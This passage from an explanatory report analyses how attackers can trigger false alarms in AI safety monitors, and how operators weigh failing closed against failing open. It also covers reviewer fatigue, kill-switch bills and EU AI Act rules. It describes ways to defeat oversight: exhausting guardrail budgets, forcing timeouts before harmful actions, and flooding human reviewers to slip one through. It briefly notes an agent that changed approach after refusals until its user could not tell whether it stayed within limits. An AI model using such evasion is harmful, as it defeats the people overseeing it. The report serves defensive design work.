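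The fallback model also needs enough capacity, because the user gets the original refusal if it has reached its rate limit. Anthropic warns developers to allow for the number of refusals they expect, but an attacker can cause many more than normal. The feature doesn't help when the first model is overloaded, because only a refusal by a safety classifier triggers it.

After one trigger causes a fallback, Anthropic's system sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. This avoids paying for another attempt that the classifier would probably stop again. In the apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another fallback if the flagged text is still in the conversation.

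Developers also have to set up the fallback everywhere their software calls the model, including in error handlers and background jobs. A subagent needs its own setting because it does not inherit one from the agent that started it. Anthropic advises giving each request its own retry allowance. If a whole session shared one, refusals in one subagent could use up the retries that another needed.

An induced refusal may also cost the victim money. Anthropic charges for refusals in three categories (biology, competing AI development and extracting a model's reasoning) even if the model has not yet written anything. It says it measures few false positives in these categories as of September 2026. It does not charge for such early refusals in cybersecurity, which suggests it expects more false positives there.

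Organisations that do defensive security work can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for fewer restrictions. This could help malware analysts, who regularly handle text planted by attackers. Opus 5.5 is not yet available through the program. Verification reduces false alarms, but a stolen account with these permissions would also face fewer checks, so some harm could be missed.

Instead of another model, a fallback can use stored answers, a fixed rule or a human, as Frichette suggests. For instance, a support system could sort tickets by keyword while its model is unavailable. A fixed rule does not react to text aimed at language models, but it may be easier to evade in other ways. An attacker might then induce a halt to get their request handled by the weaker system, so the operator should limit what the fallback can approve.

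### Saved state and clean restarts

Saving an agent's progress makes each halt much cheaper. Suppose that a task has *n* actions, that each goes ahead with probability *q*, and that any halt sends the agent back to the beginning. The method used earlier for three blocks in a row gives the average number of attempted actions needed to finish:

(1/*q*ⁿ − 1) / (1 − *q*).

The table applies this to a task of 200 actions. In the last column, the agent saves its progress after every 20 actions and returns to the latest save.

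| Chance of a halt per action | Average attempts, restarting from the beginning | Average attempts, restarting from the latest save |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 307 | 209 |
| 5% | about 570,000 | 358 |

Saves are helpful at the ordinary error rate, and essential if an attacker can raise that rate to 5 per cent. The formula assumes that each halt is independent, but if the trigger is in the agent's saved history, the agent will halt again every time it restarts from that save.

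The software should therefore save the agent's state before it opens anything from outside, and record where each later item came from. After a halt, the software can restore the agent from the last clean save and leave out the suspicious item. clawtom's operator had to do this by hand after spending half a day looking for the cause.

The software could find the trigger by removing half of the recent items and testing whether the monitor still fires. If it does, the trigger is in the remaining half. Repeating this finds one trigger among 64 items in six tests, though finding several would take more tests. The operator should run these tests on its own guardrail where possible, because a provider might count each test as another violation.

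A clean restart can also let more harm go undetected. If the alarm was genuine, an automatic restart gives a compromised agent another attempt. Limiting restarts reduces this risk, and keeping a copy of the deleted history lets investigators find out what happened.

Restoring the agent's memory does not undo what it has already done. If the agent made a payment just before the halt, it could pay again after the restart. To prevent this, it needs a record of completed actions outside the saved conversation. OpenAI's monitor for long-running sessions avoids part of the problem by pausing the session instead of ending it, so the agent keeps its state while the user investigates.

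### Alerts on spikes in halts

An unusual number of halts is one of the clearest signs of an attack. Because refusals do not show up as errors, Anthropic recommends counting refusals and successful fallbacks separately and setting an alert for when the gap between them grows. The gap is the number of requests that went unanswered. Operators should also watch the number of fallbacks, since an attacker can push every user onto a weaker model without widening the gap.

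Suppose a service checks 5,000 harmless actions an hour and wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of them. It will block 20 an hour on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 if the errors are independent. An alert set at 40 blocks an hour would almost never go off by chance, but it would catch an attack that doubled the number of blocks.

A service-wide count of halts would not catch someone who stops the same important job once a night. To notice that, the operator also has to count halts by session and by source. Two unrelated agents that stop after reading the same page are better evidence of a planted trigger than two extra halts somewhere in the service.

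Frichette recommends that when a session refuses repeatedly, the operator isolate it until someone has cleaned it. This prevents a poisoned session from disturbing others, but it is also another halt, so the operator should isolate only the affected session.

An operator who makes a monitor less sensitive whenever false alarms increase lets an attacker weaken it by triggering them. The monitor may then miss more harm, which the alarms alone would not cause. It is safer to check first whether the alarms share a source, and to leave the threshold alone until the cause is clear.

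### Testing for false positives under attack

Besides the usual tests on ordinary harmless prompts, Zhang and colleagues call for tests in which an attacker tries to cause false positives.

The result of a test depends on both the attack and the requests used. Shi and colleagues' method triggered Llama Guard 3 Vision about 83 per cent of the time with realistic requests. Two older methods succeeded only 62 and 69 per cent of the time in the same test, so a developer who tried only those would have underestimated the risk. One of the older methods succeeded 96.5 per cent of the time with the questions used to prepare the pictures, but only 68.7 per cent with new, realistic ones. A test should therefore use requests that the attacker has not prepared for, unless a real attacker could know them in advance.

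Test prompts should also be new to the monitor. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* tested ten guardrail models on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but it scored 91.0 per cent on prompts from public benchmarks and 33.8 per cent on new ones. The gap for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was 6.5 percentage points. The paper suggests that some models had been trained on the public prompts. These figures measure overall accuracy, so they do not show how much of the drop came from false positives.

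A useful test has to measure both missed harm and false positives, with and without an attack. If it measured only false positives, a monitor that never raised an alarm would get a perfect score, and the two defences that Zhang and colleagues tried would look promising even though they badly weakened the guardrail.

After adding a defence, developers should repeat the attack with an attacker who knows about the defence. If the defence is a two-out-of-three vote, for example, the attacker should optimise against all three monitors. The test should also record how many users each false alarm affects and how long the service takes to recover, since fallbacks and saved state can greatly reduce the damage without changing the false positive rate. A passing result applies only to the version tested, because an update meant to catch more harm can also make induced halts easier. Zhang and colleagues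 found that Llama Guard became easier to trigger with each new generation.

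## Failing closed or failing open when the monitor may be under attack

Whether to halt on an alarm depends on how likely the alarm is to be genuine, what a needless halt costs and how much harm the halt would prevent. Let *p* be the probability of real harm, *C* the cost of a needless halt and *L* the loss from harm that the system fails to stop. Halting costs (1 − *p*)*C* on average, because the halt is needless only if the alarm is false. Continuing costs *pL*. Halting is therefore cheaper when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

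*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose a needless halt causes a loss of 1 unit and missed harm a loss of 1,000. The operator should then halt whenever the probability *p* that an alarm is genuine exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. If one alarm in 100 is genuine, *p* is 1 per cent, about ten times the threshold, so the operator should halt on every alarm. Over 100 alarms, the needless halts would lose 99 units, while ignoring every alarm would lose 1,000.

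The formula also applies when the monitor returns no verdict. In that case, *p* is the chance that the unchecked action is harmful, and the system should fail closed if *p* is above the threshold.

The answer depends heavily on *L*, which operators mostly have to guess. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, counted letting a forbidden action through as 50 times as bad as sending a safe one to a human reviewer. A language model scored the risk of 125 coding-agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. At that ratio, the policy with the lowest total loss was to stop almost everything for review. Turan acknowledges that a smaller ratio would change the result. The result also depends on the mix of actions, since only 42 of the 125 were safe and ordinary work presumably contains a far smaller share of dangerous ones.

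People may also disagree about what counts as harm. Turan had a language model label the same actions while playing three different reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer marked 87 actions as safe, and the cautious one marked 45. Two operators using the same formula could therefore end up with very different monitors.

### What forged alarms do to the calculation

If an attacker adds 9,900 forged alarms to the original 100, only one alarm in 10,000 is genuine, and *p* falls to 0.01 per cent, a tenth of the threshold. Halting on every alarm would lose 9,999 units, while ignoring them all would still lose 1,000. Ignoring the monitor now looks like the smaller loss, which may be what the attacker wanted.

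A much smaller flood would have been enough. Ignoring the alarms causes less loss than acting on them once there are more than *L*/*C* false alarms for each genuine one, which is 1,000 in this example. The system already had 99 false alarms, so the attacker would have needed to add only 902.

The flood has not made the harm any less likely, though. One alarm is still genuine, but the operator cannot tell which. Instead of making 10,000 separate decisions, the operator could pause the affected workload once while someone investigates. If that pause causes a loss of 200 units and prevents the harm, the total loss is 800 units lower than if the operator ignored every alarm.

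The operator could also sort the alarms by source. If 9,500 of the forged alarms come from one planted document, the operator can set them aside. One in 500 of the remaining alarms is genuine, so *p* is 0.2 per cent and halting on each is worthwhile again. But an attacker who expects this could use the same document to cause the harmful action, so that the operator discards the genuine alarm with the forged ones.

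A surge of alarms suggests an attack, so an operator should not rely on a value of *p* estimated in a quiet month. The attacker may be hiding a theft or may only want an outage. A pause stops the theft but causes the outage, and early in the surge the operator often cannot tell which the attacker wants.

### Two arguments for failing closed

The first argument for failing closed is that some harm is permanent. Nobody can take back a leaked password, while an agent that stops can usually start again. This is a good reason to set *L* high for actions such as sending data outside the company. It is a weaker reason to halt everything, because most of what an agent does is easy to undo. Halts can also cause permanent losses, such as when an agent misses a bid deadline.

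The second argument is that a monitor that fails open when overloaded gives anyone planning something harmful a reason to overload it first. In the online shop built by Zhou and colleagues, allowing actions when review timed out let a payment through unreviewed. They also report that in their multi-agent test, sustained pressure used up the guardrail's token budget and it passed malicious content it would normally block, but they don't say how often this happened.

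An operator can overlook this incentive by relying on data from before anyone exploited timeouts. Suppose checks occasionally time out for ordinary technical reasons, and one unchecked action in 100,000 is harmful. That is far below the 0.1 per cent threshold, so failing open looks sensible. Attackers then learn that timeouts let actions through, and start causing a timeout just before each harmful action. Once one timeout in 500 lets a harmful action through, *p* is 0.2 per cent and the system should fail closed.

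A monitor that fails closed attracts saboteurs rather than thieves, so the better default depends partly on who is likely to attack. An agent with access to money or passwords is more attractive to thieves, who gain little from stopping it. A service with determined opponents, like the robotaxis in San Francisco, is at greater risk from people who only want it to stop.

### Three arguments against failing closed

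Failing closed makes sabotage possible, since anyone who can trigger the monitor can stop the system. Failing open doesn't stop forged alarms from halting the system unless the operator also ignores the monitor's confident verdicts, and then the monitor would no longer prevent anything. Limiting each halt to one session, or switching to a fallback, makes sabotage less rewarding while keeping the protection.

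A second objection is that some halts are dangerous. A hospital might use an AI system to watch patients' readings and warn nurses when someone is deteriorating. If a monitor stops that system at night, a patient may die because no warning comes. Software that balances supply and demand on a power grid could cause a blackout by stopping suddenly. When a needless halt would do as much damage as the harm it is meant to prevent, *C* equals *L* and the threshold rises to 50 per cent.

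Designers can often avoid this by giving the system a safe fallback. The refinery in the Triton case could shut down safely because engineers had planned for it. The hospital could go back to simple alarms that sound when a reading passes a fixed limit, and the grid software could hold its last safe settings while a human operator takes over. A good fallback makes *C* much lower, so failing closed becomes reasonable again. If there isn't one, it may be better to block only new or unusual actions and let routine control continue.

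Third, operators may respond to frequent interruptions by switching the monitor off. Permission prompts in Claude Code interrupt work in a similar way, and Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. It also found that 25 per cent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. In June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written their own rules to approve shell commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically any command.

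*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) also supports this. It examined 290 reports about agents working with files and counted 80 that involved automatic approval. It concludes that too many uninformative prompts lead people to allow everything. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

A stricter monitor can prevent less harm overall if its halts lead people to switch it off. If it catches 90 per cent of harmful actions but is switched off in a quarter of sessions, it catches 67.5 per cent overall, assuming that harm is equally common in all sessions. A monitor that catches only 80 per cent but always stays on would do better. This is a reason to make fewer mistaken halts and to make each one less disruptive. It is a weak reason to fail open, because an attacker could then get every action through by putting the monitor under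 pressure.

Claude Code's "hard denies" show how difficult it can be to choose between failing closed and failing open. The classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, including sending code or secrets to outside parties. A user who wants to proceed has to run the command personally or leave auto mode. The rule makes sense because nobody can undo a leak. But a user who leaves auto mode after a mistaken block and forgets to switch back does the rest of the work without the classifier.

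### Reversibility, scope and time to restart

Depending on the case, the same rule can justify halting on a faint suspicion or require near-certainty. The table shows this range with invented figures. A stopped session costs $50 an hour, harm the company can reverse costs $1,000 to repair, and irreversible harm costs $1 million.

| What a needless halt stops | Cost of the halt | Threshold, reversible harm | Threshold, irreversible harm |
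|---|---|---|---|
| One session for 6 minutes | $5 | 0.5% | 0.0005% |
| One session for 12 hours | $600 | 37.5% | 0.06% |
| 1,000 sessions for 6 minutes | $5,000 | 83% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 sessions for 12 hours | $600,000 | 99.8% | 37.5% |

Even a weak alarm justifies briefly halting one session if the harm would be irreversible. Stopping 1,000 sessions for half a day to prevent a $1,000 repair makes sense only if the harm is practically certain. Cutting the restart time from 12 hours to 6 minutes reduces lost session time as much as halting one session instead of 120, so faster recovery makes acting on alarms less disruptive.

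The table assumes that the potential loss, *L*, stays the same however many sessions are running. If a compromised model could do the damage in every session, *L* also grows with the number of sessions, and the case for a broad halt is much stronger.

An operator can therefore set different defaults within one system. If the guardrail times out while an agent is searching for products, the agent can carry on. If it times out before a payment, the agent should wait. An attacker can then stop payments but not the whole service, and cannot use a timeout to get a payment through.

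### What human reviewers catch

As a compromise between failing closed and failing open, many systems pause a doubtful action and ask a person, who could recognise a forged alarm that fools the monitor. However, Anthropic's figures from August 2026 suggest that people are much worse at this kind of checking than one might hope.

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, but most of the commands are probably safe, so the rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore commissioned a study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the study replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did not run anything harmful. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6 per cent), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

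The testers added almost nothing to the classifier. They blocked only six commands that it allowed, while it blocked 800 that they approved. If either could have vetoed a command, together they would have blocked 943, a rate just over half a percentage point better than the classifier's alone.

The testers' catch rate also fell, from about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue made the rate worse, but testers missed most of the dangerous commands even when fresh.

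Anthropic was promoting auto mode when it published these results, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. The study also measured only how often people missed danger, not how often they would refuse a safe command or how well they could spot a false alarm after a monitor had stopped something. Someone who knows an alarm has gone off may look more carefully than someone clicking through routine prompts. Users seem to pay more attention to some requests, since they reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval.

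Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This difference agrees with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Research on code review supports the idea that people become less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who reviewed code written by AI agents. Approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of code from GitHub's Copilot, and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of code from another agent, Devin. Changes in how much effort reviewers put into comments suggest that habit explains the rise better than learned trust in the agents does. But among reviewers whose approval rate moved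 by at least five points, 35 per cent became stricter.

The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when short of time. After one practitioner refused several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the practitioner could no longer tell whether it was staying within the limit.

### Flooding the reviewers

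If reviewers approve almost everything, forged alarms cause few lasting halts, because someone soon releases the agent. But this also helps an attacker who wants a harmful action to go ahead, and a flood of alarms can make the reviewers even less attentive.

*Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) describes an attacker who sets off many alerts with harmless feints to exhaust the people who inspect them, then hides a real attack among the feints. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates the same kind of attack on people who approve AI agents' actions.

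Turan simulated one. A single malicious action comes after a stream of harmless ones, and the guard sends some of the harmless actions to a reviewer. After *n* reviews, the chance that the reviewer judges the next action correctly is

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *K*)).

*K* is the number of reviews the person can handle without tiring, which Turan set at 25. Each review after that lowers the chance by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20 per cent.

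If an attacker adds 50 harmless actions, a cautious guard that sends 88 per cent of them for review creates 44 reviews, 19 more than the reviewer can handle. The formula then gives a 38 per cent chance of missing the malicious action, close to the 40 per cent in Turan's simulation. A more selective guard sends only 26 per cent, so the reviewer stays alert until the attacker has added about 100 harmless actions, compared with fewer than 30 under the cautious guard. With 250 added actions, the malicious action gets through about 80 per cent of the time even under the selective guard.

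The selective guard sends fewer actions for review because it requires a higher risk score, so a malicious action that scored below that level would go ahead without anyone seeing it. These success rates seem to leave out that risk.

In a related simulation, Turan looked for the share of actions that a guard should send for review. With a capacity of 25, the best share was 64 per cent, which let 42 per cent of dangerous actions through, compared with 57 per cent when the guard sent everything. The result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire and never recover, and Turan presents it as a reason to study real people. The decline in Anthropic's experiment makes the assumption plausible, although those testers began at about 17 per cent and Turan's reviewer starts out perfect.

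Huang and Zhu reach a similar conclusion with a different model. Their software highlights only one in every two, three or more alerts, so that the operator has longer to inspect each one. Highlighting fewer alerts improves accuracy but leaves more alerts uninspected, and the risk is lowest at an intermediate rate. Alerts that nobody inspects go into the record as "unknown".

An operator still has to decide what the system does with those unknown cases. Human review avoids the choice between failing open and failing closed only while reviewers can keep up. Reviewing the 10,000 alarms in the earlier example at two minutes each would take one person 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. If actions wait for review, the flood causes an outage, but if they go ahead unreviewed after a time limit, the real attack may be among them. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is to pause in doubtful cases, so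 many ambiguous alarms would lead to many pauses.

Operators may not notice when reviewers stop keeping up. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that this can go on for a long time before any visible failure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking for it by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. It also recommends rotating reviewers and not assigning reviews to people who benefit when the agent's work is approved. *Habituation at the Gate* proposes a second look whenever one person has approved many requests in a row.

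None of this gives reviewers more time, so they also need to make fewer decisions. They could judge a group of alarms from one source together, and see individual requests only when the action would be hard to undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether a user could recover from a mistake, and that irreversible actions should need extra confirmation. The classifier should probably stay in place as well, since people missed most of what it caught in the August results.

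### Who can order a stop

A person or a government may also order a stop directly, rather than leave it to software applying the operator's rule. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The product also blocks the credentials the agent needs, and the vendor promises that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. A mistaken order would presumably hold just as well, so a company has to protect access to the switch as carefully as it protects the agents.

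US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. It has not become law, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January.

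The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require some AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down completely. The bill applies to AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

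The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Covered incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, interference with a lawful shutdown order, and loss of control over the system. Incidents during structured testing do not count, so Broadband Breakfast questions whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach that prompted it.

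The bill does not mention halts that an attacker causes on purpose. It does not require automatic shutdowns either, and an attacker would find it much harder to get a halt from an official who has to consult two colleagues than from a classifier. But the bill's definition of a loss of control covers any system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. An agent that follows instructions planted in a web page could fit that definition, even if it does little damage. An attacker might therefore be able to create the grounds for an order, although the Secretary would not have to issue one, and any order would have to be proportionate.

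Some of the bill's provisions could limit the damage from a mistaken halt. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as graduated measures such as slowing a system down or moving work to a backup or an earlier version. But the bill would only require the Secretary to consider these things, and it does not guarantee that a backup will exist.

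Reversing a mistaken order could be slow. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force during that time, and the request would count as refused if the Secretary did not answer. A system that hospitals or utilities depend on could therefore be down for a week before the Secretary's decision was final. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

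The penalties also favour stopping. A company that defied an order could pay up to $20 million a day, but the bill sets no penalty for a needless order. In the decision rule, the penalty for defiance raises the company's own *L*, while the company and its users still bear the harm from a needless halt.

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, predicts that officials are more likely to misuse the power than to use it to stop an emergency. According to the article, supporters of a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" abandoned it partly because it could create a single point of failure. Thierer is mainly concerned about abuse by the government, but a central switch would also be a valuable target for outside attackers. The bill's supporters reply that companies currently have no legal duty to keep a working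 off switch. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) adds that the Department of Commerce had to use an export law to shut down two Anthropic models.

A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give the Secretary of Commerce a similar power to suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

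### What EU law requires

The European Commission's online copy of *Article 14*, the EU AI Act's article on human oversight, requires providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk to let the people in charge interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". This addresses the danger of stopping a hospital or grid system halfway through its work. A provider who has planned for a safe stop will also suffer less when an attacker triggers a shutdown.

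Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to detect anomalies and to remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output, which matters for anyone who reviews a monitor's alarms. But the article concerns people who decide to stop a system. It sets no rules for software that stops one automatically, or for what should happen when reviewers receive more alarms than they can handle.

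The European Commission's *Article 15*, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, comes closer to addressing the problem. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Someone who stops a system with planted text has affected its performance, so a regulator could read the article as covering induced halts, although it does not name them. But a provider might argue that a cautious monitor is working as intended and is not a vulnerability.

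Article 15 also suggests backup or fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, without choosing between failing open and failing closed.
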